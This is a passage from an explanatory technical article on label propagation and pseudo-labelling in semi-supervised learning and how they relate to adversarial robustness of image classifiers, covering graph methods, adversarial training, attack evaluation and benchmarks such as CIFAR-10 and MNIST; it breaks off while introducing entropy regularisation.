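# Label propagation and pseudo-labelling, and their effect on robustness to adversarial inputs

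## Unlabelled data and adversarial inputs: the background

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled. Labelling is often the expensive part, because anyone can collect a million photographs from the web, but a person has to record what each one shows. Semi-supervised learning combines a small labelled set with a much larger unlabelled one, and aims to produce a better classifier than the labelled set alone would yield. Label propagation and pseudo-labelling are semi-supervised methods in which a machine supplies the missing labels.

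A very slight, carefully chosen change to an image can make a good classifier get it wrong, and improving accuracy on ordinary inputs does not necessarily fix this. Defending against such changes takes a lot of training data, so researchers became interested in using unlabelled examples. Four research groups independently tried this in 2019, including Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*.

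### Learning from unlabelled examples

*An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Ouali, Hudelot and Tami, 2020) opens with a standard toy problem in which points in the plane form two interlocking crescents, one for each class. Only six points are labelled, three in each crescent. Many boundaries separate those six points correctly, and some of them cut through both crescents. Adding the unlabelled points makes the crescents visible, and the obvious boundary is then the one that follows the empty gap between them. The unlabelled points show only where the data lie, so using them to infer classes requires an assumption.

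Methods that learn from unlabelled data assume that labels are related to how the data is distributed. The mildest form of this, the smoothness assumption, is that two points close together in a densely populated region share a label. The cluster assumption extends this to whole clusters, so that points in the same cluster probably belong to the same class. Equivalently, the boundary between classes runs through sparsely populated regions, since a boundary through a dense region would split a cluster in two.

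Images need a further assumption because they have so many dimensions. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, and in a space that large, distances between points are much the same whether or not the points share a class. The manifold assumption is that real images lie on a thin curved surface (a manifold) with far fewer dimensions, and that points close together along this surface tend to share a label. The crescents are a simple example, because the two tips of one crescent are far apart in a straight line, and a point of the other class may well be closer, but an unbroken chain of neighbours connects the two tips.

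These assumptions may not hold for a given dataset. If one cluster contains two classes, the unlabelled points move the decision boundary to the wrong place, and Ouali and colleagues warn that a classifier can get worse when the assumptions don't suit the problem.

A transductive semi-supervised method labels only the unlabelled points it is given, while an inductive one produces a rule, such as a trained neural network, that classifies any new input. On the crescents, a transductive method labels each point in the picture. If another point arrives, the whole calculation has to run again, and some old labels may change. Vladimir Vapnik, who introduced the term "transduction" in computer science, defended the approach by arguing that finding a general rule is harder than answering specific cases, so one should not look for a rule merely to answer those cases. The distinction affects how an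 attacker can fool the method. An attacker can wait until a network is trained and then alter an input, but a purely transductive method has no separate stage after training, so the attacker has to alter the set of points that the method is labelling.

### "Label propagation" and "pseudo-label"

Label propagation here means a graph method. Each example is a node, each edge has a weight that reflects the similarity of the two examples it joins, and labels spread along the edges from the labelled nodes to the others. A pseudo-label is a machine-assigned label that training treats as true, whether a graph method or a neural network produced it. The best-known source of pseudo-labels is self-training, in which a model is trained on the labelled data, labels the unlabelled data, and is trained again on both.

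The robustness literature uses these terms more loosely. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, write that labels "can be propagated" from labelled examples to unlabelled ones. Their procedure is a form of self-training that uses no graph. A network trained on the labelled images predicts a class for each unlabelled image.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

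Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make a network misclassify an image by adding a barely perceptible change, which they computed by maximising the network's prediction error. A second network trained on different examples could also misclassify the same altered image.

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed by a small amount so that a classifier gets it wrong. The perturbation budget, ε, limits the size of the change. For images, the limit usually applies to each pixel value separately (the ℓ∞ norm). Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move each of the 3,072 values in a 32×32 colour image by at most 8 steps in either direction, about 3% of the range. Some work instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole change (the ℓ2 norm),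 which allows large changes to a few pixels if the others stay almost the same.

Researchers choose ε so that the correct label should survive any permitted change, but this is only approximately true at 8/255. In a small study for *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues showed people small images that an attack had altered to fool their best network. They estimated that about 10% of these images no longer fitted their original label. People score around 90% on such images, so 100% is not a sensible target for a network.

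### Standard, robust and certified accuracy

Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier gets right. Its counterpart under attack is easiest to define through errors. For a classifier *f* and a random input *x* with correct label *y*, Carmon and colleagues define the robust error, in the per-pixel case, as

$$\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{robust}}(f)=\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\text{there is an } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon \text{ and } f(x')\neq y\big].$$

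An input counts towards robust error if the model misclassifies it under any permitted change. Leaving the input unchanged (*x′* = *x*) is permitted, so robust error is at least as large as standard error.

Computing this quantity exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public benchmark and leaderboard for robust classifiers, point out that the problem is NP-hard even for very small networks. Researchers therefore report robust accuracy as the share of test inputs that stay correct under the strongest attack they tried. This is an upper bound, because a better attack might cause more errors. Certified accuracy, the share of inputs for which there is a proof that no change within the budget alters the correct answer, is a lower bound. Suppose a classifier gets 90% of test images right, an attack cuts this to 60%, and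 a proof covers 40%. The true figure then lies between 40% and 60%.

Randomized smoothing is the main way to certify the robustness of large networks. It replaces a classifier with a smoothed one, which returns the class that the original predicts most often when Gaussian noise is added to the input. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved a tight guarantee for the smoothed classifier against changes of limited Euclidean length. On the ImageNet image dataset, they certified 49% accuracy against changes shorter than 0.5. The guarantee doesn't cover the original network, and in practice it depends on sampling. Carmon and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies of each image for their guarantee.

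### Adversarial training

The most durable defence is to train on attacked inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, δ for the change to the input, and *L* for the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer moves away from the label *y*. The inner maximum represents an attacker looking for the permitted change that raises the loss most. The trainer then looks for weights that keep even this worst-case loss low, which is the outer minimum. In practice, for each batch of examples, the trainer runs an attack on the current network to alter each example, then updates the weights using the altered examples and their original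 labels. A common version runs ten attack steps on every batch, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that each training iteration then takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

It was not obvious that this would work, since neither half of the problem has a shape that guarantees a good solution. Mądry and colleagues tested the inner half by starting their attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The attack ended in many different places, but nearly always with about the same loss and with no extreme outliers, which suggested that a decent attack finds changes close to the worst that any gradient-based method could find. Their network for the small-image benchmark CIFAR-10 kept 46% accuracy under attack on new images but, as Uesato and colleagues note, almost 100% on its training images. The problem was therefore carrying robustness over to new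 images, and more training examples are the natural remedy. The formula requires a label *y* for each example, and machine-made labels can supply it.

### The attacks, and why weak ones flatter a defence

Four attacks recur in the experiments on pseudo-labels. Each relies, at least in part, on complete knowledge of the network, which lets the attacker calculate how the loss changes with each pixel.

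- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, changes every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss: *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ*L*).
- Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind and, after each one, pulls the image back inside the budget; "20-step FGSM" is essentially the same thing.
- MultiTargeted runs projected gradient once for each wrong class, each time pushing the image towards that class.
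- AutoAttack combines two self-tuning versions of projected gradient with two different attacks, one of which needs only the network's outputs.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced FGSM and reported that one network misclassified 89.4% of the images altered by this method, with an average confidence of 97.6%, so high confidence does not show that an input is clean.

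An adversarial example may exist even when an attack fails to find one. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with one input variable and three classes in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, which introduced the MultiTargeted attack. If the input moves right, one wrong class's score approaches the correct class's but doesn't exceed it within the perturbation budget. If it moves left, the other wrong class's score does exceed it. An ordinary attack tries to increase the score of whichever wrong class scores higher at its random starting point, so half the time it moves right and gets stuck. With two random starts, it finds the adversarial example 75% of the time. MultiTargeted always finds it in this example, because it tries each wrong class in turn.

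Other failures are numerical. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero and no longer indicates which way to change the input. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed this on one published defence by dividing the network's raw scores by a constant, which made the same attack far more effective without changing any of the network's decisions. They built AutoAttack to avoid such failures and ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10 percentage points. Adversarial training held up much better, with the MultiTargeted attack lowering the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained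 CIFAR-10 network only from 46% to 44%.

Weak attacks can distort comparisons between models as well as individual scores, so a robust accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing which attack was used. Uesato and colleagues trained a network with 100,000 extra unlabelled images and compared it with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, which used only the labelled images. Under 20-step FGSM, the network trained with extra images had a robust accuracy 2.3 points higher (59.41% against 57.11%). Under MultiTargeted, a stronger attack, the advantage was only 0.06 points (52.64% against 52.58%). It grew to 3.7 points under MultiTargeted with 200,000 extra images and a much deeper network, so a real gain was possible, but in the first comparison the weaker attack showed a gain where there was almost none.

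### The two benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from two collections of very small images. One of them, CIFAR-10, has 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). These images are a labelled subset of 80 Million Tiny Images, a much larger collection from the web. The larger collection is an obvious source of similar unlabelled images. The usual limit on the adversarial perturbation is ε = 8/255.

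That benchmark is still far from solved. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the models on the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary ones. The most robust network for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 reaches 93.6% standard accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) and 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The 98 listed models average 87.49% and 53.44%, while the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% standard accuracy. Because the robust models are less accurate on unaltered images, any claim that pseudo-labels help has to be judged on both measures.

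SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains photographed digits from 0 to 9. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Street View House Numbers* lists 73,257 training images, 26,032 test images and 531,131 "extra" images. The extra images have true labels, so an experimenter can remove them, have a machine assign new ones, and compare the result with training on the true labels. Uesato and colleagues use a budget of 0.01 on SVHN, less than a third of their CIFAR-10 budget. An SVHN score of 84% and a CIFAR-10 score of 54% are therefore weak evidence about which method is better.

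### Two different attackers

Machine-made labels raise two security questions. One is whether training on them makes a classifier harder to fool. In that case, the attacker alters a test input after training, within a perturbation budget, and robust or certified accuracy measures the damage.

An attacker may also try to corrupt the labelling itself by altering the training data, which is called poisoning. This happens before test time and need not involve changing any test input. The attacker might post images where a web crawler will collect them, shift a few points so that a graph connects them to the wrong neighbours, or add and delete edges in the graph. Poisoning can produce wrong labels, and later wrong behaviour in any model trained on them.

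A good defence against test-time attacks may not help against label tampering, and can even make the tampering more harmful. When adversarial training uses a pseudo-labelled image, the pseudo-label replaces *y* in the formula above, and the network learns to give that label for every permitted change to the image, even if the label is wrong.

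## How labels spread over a graph of neighbouring examples

*Semi-Supervised Learning with Graphs* (Zhu, 2005) shows two handwritten 2s that are far apart when compared pixel by pixel, and a row of other 2s that leads from one to the other, each image close to the next. If the first image has a label, the row is a reason to give the last one the same label, even if the images in between are unlabelled. A similar chain of neighbours connects the two tips of a crescent in the toy problem. Label propagation turns this reasoning into a calculation.

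Xiaojin Zhu and Zoubin Ghahramani published the first form of label propagation in a 2002 technical report from Carnegie Mellon University. Network scientists use the same name for a different algorithm, which finds communities in a network by giving every node its own label, then repeatedly changing each node's label to the most common one among its neighbours. Zhu and Ghahramani's procedure has four steps.

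1. Make every example a node, labelled or not, and give the edge between nodes *i* and *j* the weight $w_{ij}=\exp(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/\sigma^2)$.
2. Divide each row of the weight matrix *W* by its sum, so that the weights leaving a node add up to 1: $P_{ij}=w_{ij}/\sum_k w_{ik}$.
3. Replace the value at every node with the weighted average of its neighbours' values: $f \leftarrow Pf$.
4. Reset the labelled nodes to their given labels, and repeat from step 3 until the values settle.

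The weight between two examples is a Gaussian function of their distance, and the length scale σ controls how fast it falls. The weight is 0.37 at distance σ, about 0.02 at 2σ, and about 0.0001 at 3σ. Distant examples therefore have almost no direct effect on each other, and a label reaches a distant example almost entirely through the examples in between.

With two classes, each node holds one number *f* between 0 and 1, and unlabelled nodes that end above ½ get label 1. With more classes, each node holds one number per class and gets the class with the largest number. Step 4 resets the labelled nodes to their given labels, which Zhu calls clamping, so that they keep influencing their neighbours. With averaging alone, every node in a connected graph would end up with much the same value.

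### A chain of four nodes

As a small example, four nodes form a chain A, u₁, u₂, B. Node A has label 1, node B has label 0, and u₁ and u₂ have no label. The edges A–u₁ and u₁–u₂ have weight 1, and the edge u₂–B has weight 0.25, as if B were further away.

The unlabelled nodes u₁ and u₂ both start at 0. After row normalisation, the new value of u₁ is the average of the values of A and u₂. The weights at u₂ add up to 1.25, so its new value is 0.8 times the value of u₁ plus 0.2 times the value of B, which is always 0.

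| Step | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| limit | 5/6 ≈ 0.83 | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 |

Every two steps, the remaining distance to the limit shrinks to 40% of what it was. Both nodes end above ½, so both get label 1, and the boundary between the classes falls on the weak edge next to B. If all three edges had weight 1, the values would settle at 2/3 and 1/3, and u₂ would get label 0. The unlabelled points and their spacing therefore determine where the boundary goes, as they should under the cluster assumption.

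### The harmonic solution

Repeated averaging is one way to find these values. Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty (2003), in *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions*, reached the same values by minimising an energy, a number that is large when strongly linked nodes have different values:

$$E(f)=\tfrac12\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,\big(f(i)-f(j)\big)^2 .$$

The labelled nodes keep their labels, and the unlabelled values are free. At the minimum, a small change in any free value *f*(*i*) makes no difference to the energy, so its derivative is zero:

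$$2\sum_j w_{ij}\big(f(i)-f(j)\big)=0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f(i)=\frac{1}{d_i}\sum_j w_{ij}f(j),\qquad d_i=\sum_j w_{ij}.$$

Each unlabelled node's value equals the weighted average of its neighbours' values. Mathematicians call a function with this property harmonic, hence the name of the method. The averaging procedure stops once the values satisfy this property, because another round would change nothing.

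To solve for all the free values at once, list the labelled nodes first and split *W* into blocks, with $W_{uu}$ for weights among unlabelled nodes and $W_{ul}$ for weights from unlabelled to labelled ones. Let *D* be the diagonal matrix of the sums $d_i$. The averaging property then reads $D_{uu}f_u=W_{uu}f_u+W_{ul}f_l$, and rearranging gives

$$f_u=(D_{uu}-W_{uu})^{-1}W_{ul}f_l .$$

For the chain, this is

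$$f_u=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&1.25\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\frac{1}{1.5}\begin{pmatrix}1.25&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}5/6\\2/3\end{pmatrix},$$

the limit in the table. The matrix *D* − *W* is the graph Laplacian, and many authors therefore call the method Laplace learning.

Zhu's thesis proves that the averaging reaches this solution whatever values the unlabelled nodes start from. Some of each row's weight goes to labelled nodes, so the starting values have less influence after every round. The proof requires a labelled node in every connected part of the graph. In a part without one, any constant value satisfies the averaging property, and the inverse doesn't exist.

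Allowing fractional values makes the problem easy, because the harmonic solution is always unique and takes one matrix calculation. If every node had to be exactly 0 or 1, minimising the same energy would mean finding the cut through the graph with the lowest total weight. For the chain, that cut is the edge u₂–B, which gives an energy of 0.25, compared with 1/6 for the harmonic solution. But in a longer chain whose edges all have weight 1, cutting any one edge gives the same energy, so the best labelling isn't unique. With several classes, finding the best cut is generally NP-hard.

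Zhu and colleagues also give two physical interpretations of *f*. In one, a particle starts at an unlabelled node, moves from node *i* to node *j* with probability $P_{ij}$, and stops at the first labelled node it reaches. Then *f*(*i*) is the probability that a particle starting at *i* stops at a node with label 1. In the example, the particle moves from u₂ to u₁ with probability 4/5 and to B with probability 1/5. From u₁ it moves to A or back to u₂ with equal probability. A particle starting at u₂ therefore stops at A with probability 2/3.

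The graph can also be read as an electrical circuit. Each edge becomes a resistor with resistance $1/w_{ij}$, the nodes with label 1 connect to a one-volt supply, and the nodes with label 0 connect to ground. The voltage at each remaining node is its value *f*. In the chain, the resistances are 1, 1 and 4 ohms, so a sixth of the voltage drops across each of the first two resistors and the rest across the third. The voltages at u₁ and u₂ are 5/6 and 4/6, and the power lost as heat, 1/6 of a watt, equals the energy *E*. If many weak edges join two groups with strong internal edges, the large resistors between the groups conduct well together because they are in parallel, so the groups' voltages move towards each other.

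### When one class takes over

The ½ threshold works when the classes are well separated, and often fails otherwise. Zhu and colleagues tried the method on 1,100 images each of the handwritten digits 1 and 2. Almost all the values were close to 1, so the threshold put most of the images in class "1". The 1s vary less than the 2s, so they have heavier edges. Real 1s still tended to have higher values than real 2s, so the ranking of the values was informative.

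Their remedy, class-mass normalisation, uses a known or estimated share *q* of examples in class 1. It adds up the values for each class over the unlabelled nodes and rescales the totals to match. Node *i* gets label 1 if

$$q\,\frac{f(i)}{\sum_j f(j)}>(1-q)\,\frac{1-f(i)}{\sum_j\big(1-f(j)\big)} .$$

This correction can change the labels in the four-node chain. The class 1 scores sum to 5/6 + 2/3 = 3/2, and the class 0 scores sum to 1/2. With *q* = ½, u₂ scores 0.22 for class 1 and 0.33 for class 0, so its label flips to 0, while u₁ keeps label 1. The flip fixes an error if the classes really are equal in size, but introduces one if u₂ belongs with A.

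The correction works well only if the estimate of *q* is accurate. In his thesis, Zhu estimates *q* from the labelled examples and finds that accuracy can be high with one label per class, fall with a few more labels, and then rise again. With one label per class, the estimate is an even split, which happened to be nearly right for many of his datasets. Ten labels drawn at random may give a much worse estimate. *Label Propagation and Quadratic Criterion* (Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux, 2006) recommends the correction when there are enough labels to estimate the class sizes and the unlabelled data come from the same distribution as the labelled data. Images collected from the web might not meet the second condition.

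### Letting the given labels change

Clamping suits labels that are certain to be correct. Bengio and colleagues point out that people make labelling mistakes, and that even a correctly labelled example can mislead if it lies in a region that belongs mostly to another class. If either kind of example is clamped, it keeps spreading the wrong label to its neighbours for as long as the procedure runs.

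Zhou, Bousquet and colleagues (2003), in *Learning with Local and Global Consistency*, replaced clamping with a compromise. Their matrix *F* has a row for each example and a column for each class. The matrix *Y* has the same shape and records the given labels, with a 1 in the right column for each labelled example and zeros everywhere else. They set the weight from each node to itself to zero, so that no node reinforces itself, and normalise the weights symmetrically as $S=D^{-1/2}WD^{-1/2}$. The iteration is

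$$F(t+1)=\alpha S\,F(t)+(1-\alpha)Y,$$

with α between 0 and 1. In each round a node takes a share α of its new score from its neighbours and the rest from its original label, if it has one. Starting from *F*(0) = *Y* and writing out the rounds gives

$$F(t)=(\alpha S)^{t}\,Y+(1-\alpha)\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}(\alpha S)^i\,Y .$$

The eigenvalues of *S* lie between −1 and 1, so the first term dies out and the sum converges to

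$$F^*=(1-\alpha)(I-\alpha S)^{-1}Y .$$

The same answer minimises a cost with two parts:

$$Q(F)=\tfrac12\Big(\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}\Big\|\frac{F_i}{\sqrt{D_{ii}}}-\frac{F_j}{\sqrt{D_{jj}}}\Big\|^2+\mu\sum_i\|F_i-Y_i\|^2\Big),\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{1+\mu}.$$

One part of the objective penalises differences between the scores of linked nodes, after scaling for how well connected each node is. The other penalises departures from the original labels. The method can now change a given label when this reduces the first penalty by more than it increases the second. The second penalty also applies to unlabelled nodes, whose rows in *Y* are zero, so it pulls their scores towards zero.

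Zhou and colleagues set α to 0.99, which gives the original labels very little weight. On the four-node chain, this setting changes B's label from 0 to 1, with a score of 0.108 for class 1 and 0.066 for class 0. B has one weak edge, while A is better connected, so all four nodes end up with A's label. With α = 0.5, B keeps its label and u₂ also gets label 0. The higher setting corrects B's label if that label was a mistake, but it would change a correct label on such an isolated example in the same way.

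On the crescents problem, with one labelled point in each crescent, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a support vector machine (a standard classifier trained on the labelled points alone) both drew boundaries that cut across the crescents. The method spread the labels along each crescent, and after 400 iterations its scores separated the two cleanly.

The method made fewer errors than the nearest-neighbour classifier, the support vector machine, and the harmonic method with class-mass normalisation on 3,874 images of the handwritten digits 1 to 4, with 4 to 50 labels. When the distance measure also allowed for shifting an image by one pixel, the error rate with 30 labels was about 1%. Much of the performance therefore depends on a sensible measure of similarity.

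The results were closer on text, in an experiment with 3,970 newsgroup messages about cars, motorcycles, baseball and hockey. The harmonic method did very well with 4 labelled messages, got worse with 10, and ended somewhat ahead of Zhou and colleagues' method as the number of labels increased further. Zhou and colleagues attribute this pattern to the class-size estimate. The four topics are nearly equal in size, so a sample with one label from each gets the proportions almost exactly right by luck. In all these comparisons, they gave the competing methods their best parameter settings, because they knew of no reliable way to choose settings from so few labels. The results therefore show what each method can reach, and a user without extra labels for tuning might do worse.

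Either approach can also start from another classifier's guesses. Zhou and colleagues put a support vector machine's output on the crescents into *Y*, and the spreading smoothed out its mistakes. Zhu attaches an extra node holding the other classifier's answer to each unlabelled example, and gives the step to that node a probability of 0.1. This combination was more accurate at telling odd digits from even ones than the support vector machine or the harmonic method alone.

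### Choosing the scale and the graph

The user has to choose the weights through the length scale σ, and a value that is too large or too small can spoil the result. When σ is very large, all the weights are nearly equal, so each unlabelled value approaches the plain average of the given labels. Zhu and colleagues show that when σ is very small, the method reduces to repeatedly finding the unlabelled point closest to any labelled point, giving it the same label, and adding it to the labelled set. On a toy dataset of two grids joined by a few points, this made the labels of the more tightly spaced grid spread into the other.

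Zhu and colleagues proposed choosing σ automatically by minimising the average uncertainty of the labels. Uncertainty is lowest at σ = 0, where every label is copied with full confidence, so they mixed a small uniform probability into the transition matrix to remove this unwanted minimum. They could then learn a separate scale for each of the 256 pixels in the images of 1s and 2s. In one split with 92 labels, this raised accuracy from 94.7% to 98.0% with the plain threshold, and from 97.3% to 98.6% with class-mass normalisation. Later work often adapts the scale to the local density instead. *Graph-based Semi-Supervised Learning via Maximum Discrimination* (2026) divides the squared distance between two points by the product of their own neighbourhood distances, so that points in sparse regions still have neighbours with meaningful weight.

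Which edges exist matters as much as their weights. Zhu ran the same task, 1s against 2s, on six graphs. For images of 16 × 16 and 8 × 8 pixels, he either connected every pair of images, kept only each image's ten nearest neighbours, or kept those neighbours and set all their weights to 1. The accuracies differed widely. Sparse graphs beat full ones, even with all the weights equal, and the smaller images seemed to work better, perhaps because averaging pixels hides small shifts in position. The better graphs also beat support vector machines once there were more than a handful of labels. Zhu explains that full graphs do worse because many tiny weights between classes add up to a strong connection, as with the parallel resistors in the circuit.

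The distance measure only has to work well between nearby examples. Two newsgroup messages at opposite ends of a discussion may share few words, but messages often quote the one before, so each is close to the next. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is why the harmonic method beat ordinary classifiers by a wide margin on newsgroup text. The method did not beat the support vector machine at separating odd digits from even ones, where nothing similar links the five quite different shapes in each class.

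Researchers can use their knowledge of the data to choose a graph's edges when ready-made distances fail. In his thesis, Zhu identified ten people in 5,254 low-quality webcam images from a university lounge, about a third of which show no face. He linked images taken within two seconds of each other, because people move slowly; images from the same half-day with similar clothing colours; and images further apart in time with similar faces. He calls the design of such graphs "more of an art than science". More recent systems instead compute distances from a neural network's internal features, so the quality of the graph depends on whether the network has learned good features.

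Bengio and colleagues proved that when each point in the graph connects only to near neighbours, the number of separate regions that share a label can't exceed the number of labelled examples. In a region without a labelled example, no label keeps the values different from those around them, so lowering them towards zero always reduces the quantity being minimised. If the true classes alternate between many separate regions, each region needs its own labelled example, and the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of independent ways the data vary. Printed digits vary in only a few ways, but photographs of complicated scenes may vary in hundreds.

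### Very few labels

The harmonic solution can become very inaccurate when labels are scarcest, which is when the method ought to be most useful. Calder, Cook and colleagues (2020) tested it in *Poisson Learning* on MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. With 16 labels per class, it reached about 95% accuracy. With one label per class, it averaged 16.1% over 100 random choices of labels, barely better than the 10% expected from guessing. Copying the label of the nearest labelled image in the graph gave 55.8% with the same number of labels.

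Label propagation fails when very few nodes are labelled. With ten labelled nodes among 70,000, a random walk takes so long to reach one that its end point hardly depends on where it started. Every unlabelled node then has nearly the same scores, close to an average of the given labels weighted by how well connected the labelled nodes are, with sharp spikes at the labelled nodes. Almost every node therefore gets the class whose labelled example is best connected.

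Calder and colleagues found that the scores still contained useful information. When they subtracted the common average before choosing the largest score, accuracy with one label per class rose from 16% to 85.9%. Their own method, Poisson learning, includes this correction. It starts the random walks at the labelled nodes and removes the average label, so it counts only the early steps, when a particle's position still depends on its origin. It reached 90.2% with one label per class. On the harder CIFAR-10 photographs, Poisson learning was 40.7% accurate with one label per class and the harmonic method 10.4%, but the harmonic method's accuracy rose to 66.6% with 160 labels per class.

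Better features reduce the problem but don't remove it. David and Weinshall (2026), in *Follow the Geometry, Not the Model*, compared methods on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using features from a network trained without labels. With one label per class, the harmonic method reached 29.4% accuracy, compared with 31.0% for copying the label of the nearest labelled image and 38.6% for Poisson learning. With four labels per class, the harmonic method reached 47.7%, which beat copying (43.4%) and was only 2.4 points behind Poisson learning. Features from a stronger network, trained on 142 million outside images, raised the harmonic method's one-label accuracy to 57.1%, still slightly below the 58.4% from copying. Low accuracy with very few labels may therefore be due as much to the propagation rule as to the graph.

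### Large datasets and new examples

A full weight matrix is impractical for large datasets. For 60,000 images it has 3.6 billion entries, and Bengio and colleagues note that the time to solve the system grows with the cube of the number of examples. If each image keeps edges only to its ten nearest neighbours, there are at most 600,000 edges, and each round of averaging takes time proportional to the number of edges. Calder and colleagues ran Poisson learning, which uses the same kind of averaging, on a graph of this size in about 8 seconds on a laptop, not counting the time to build the graph. In Zhu's experiments, sparsity also made the method more accurate.

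New examples add to the cost, since the method is transductive. *DynLP* (2026) addresses this by updating the labels in parallel batches as the data change. Bengio and colleagues offer a cheaper approximation for a single new example *x*, which keeps all the old labels fixed and minimises the cost over the new one alone. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the answer is

$$\hat y(x)=\frac{\sum_j w(x,x_j)\,\hat y_j}{\sum_j w(x,x_j)},$$

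a weighted average of the values already assigned to its neighbours, including the ones that propagation supplied. This turns a transductive method into an inductive one. It still requires storing every example and comparing each new input with all of them, and an error that propagation made in one region passes on to every new example that lands there.

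## Pseudo-labels from a network's own predictions: Lee's method and its successors

A neural network that supplies the features for a similarity graph can also supply the labels itself. *Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) describes about the simplest way to do this, which needs no graph. Each time the network processes an unlabelled image during training, the class to which it currently gives the highest probability becomes the target.

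Lee also merged the separate stages of self-training. One network trains on labelled and unlabelled images at the same time and recomputes the pseudo-labels at every weight update, so an image's pseudo-label may change from 3 to 8 during training.

### The loss and its schedule

The quantity that training minimises has a labelled part and an unlabelled part:

$$L=\frac1n\sum_{m=1}^{n}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\ell(y_i^m,f_i^m)+\alpha(t)\,\frac1{n'}\sum_{m=1}^{n'}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\ell(y_i'^m,f_i'^m).$$

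Here *C* is the number of classes, *f* the network's outputs, *y* the true label (1 for the right class and 0 for the others), *y′* the pseudo-label in the same form, and ℓ the cross-entropy, a standard loss. Each batch held *n* = 32 labelled and *n′* = 256 unlabelled images. Each part is an average over its own images, so the larger number of unlabelled images doesn't decide the balance between them. The weight α(*t*) does, and it changes with the epoch *t*, the number of passes through the training data:

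$$\alpha(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<100\\[2pt] 3\,\dfrac{t-100}{500} & 100\le t<600\\[2pt] 3 & t\ge 600.\end{cases}$$

For the first 100 epochs, the network learns from labelled images alone. The unlabelled part of the loss has 1.5 times the weight of the labelled part by epoch 350, and three times the weight from epoch 600.

An untrained network guesses the right digit about one time in ten, so if α were 3 from the start, most of each update would go into fitting random labels. The network could also make the unlabelled loss small by giving every image the same class, since its pseudo-labels would agree with its predictions. Lee warned that too high an α disturbs training even on the labelled images, while too low an α wastes the unlabelled ones. He expected that slowly increasing α would steer training away from poor solutions, so that most pseudo-labels would be right by the time they carried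 much weight.

### Results on handwritten digits

Lee tested the method on the MNIST digits with a network that had a single hidden layer of 5,000 units. He also tried it after pre-training, in which the network first learned, without labels, to reconstruct images from copies with about half the pixels blanked out. For the pre-trained network, he delayed the rise in α to run from epoch 200 to epoch 800. The table gives the percentage of test digits that each version got wrong. The last column shows the Manifold Tangent Classifier, the strongest earlier method in his comparison.

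| Labelled images | Labelled images only | With pseudo-labels | With pseudo-labels and pre-training | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21.89 | 16.15 | 10.49 | 12.03 |
| 600 | 8.57 | 5.03 | 4.01 | 5.13 |
| 1,000 | 6.59 | 4.30 | 3.46 | 3.64 |
| 3,000 | 3.72 | 2.80 | 2.69 | 2.57 |

Pseudo-labels helped at every size of labelled set, but the gain shrank from 5.7 points with 100 labels to 0.9 with 3,000. With 100 labels and no pre-training, the method was well behind the best earlier one, so the result that made it attractive also depended on pre-training. The 100-label figures are also the least certain, averaging 30 random choices of labelled images with a 95% confidence interval of 1 to 1.5 points either way. Lee chose some of the settings using a separate set of 1,000 labelled images, ten times as many as the network trained on in the 100-label case. A user with only 100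 labels couldn't do this.

### Is it entropy regularisation?

Lee explained the gains through the cluster assumption. The link is entropy, a measure of how undecided a prediction is:

$$H(p)=-\sum_{c}p_c\log p_c .$$

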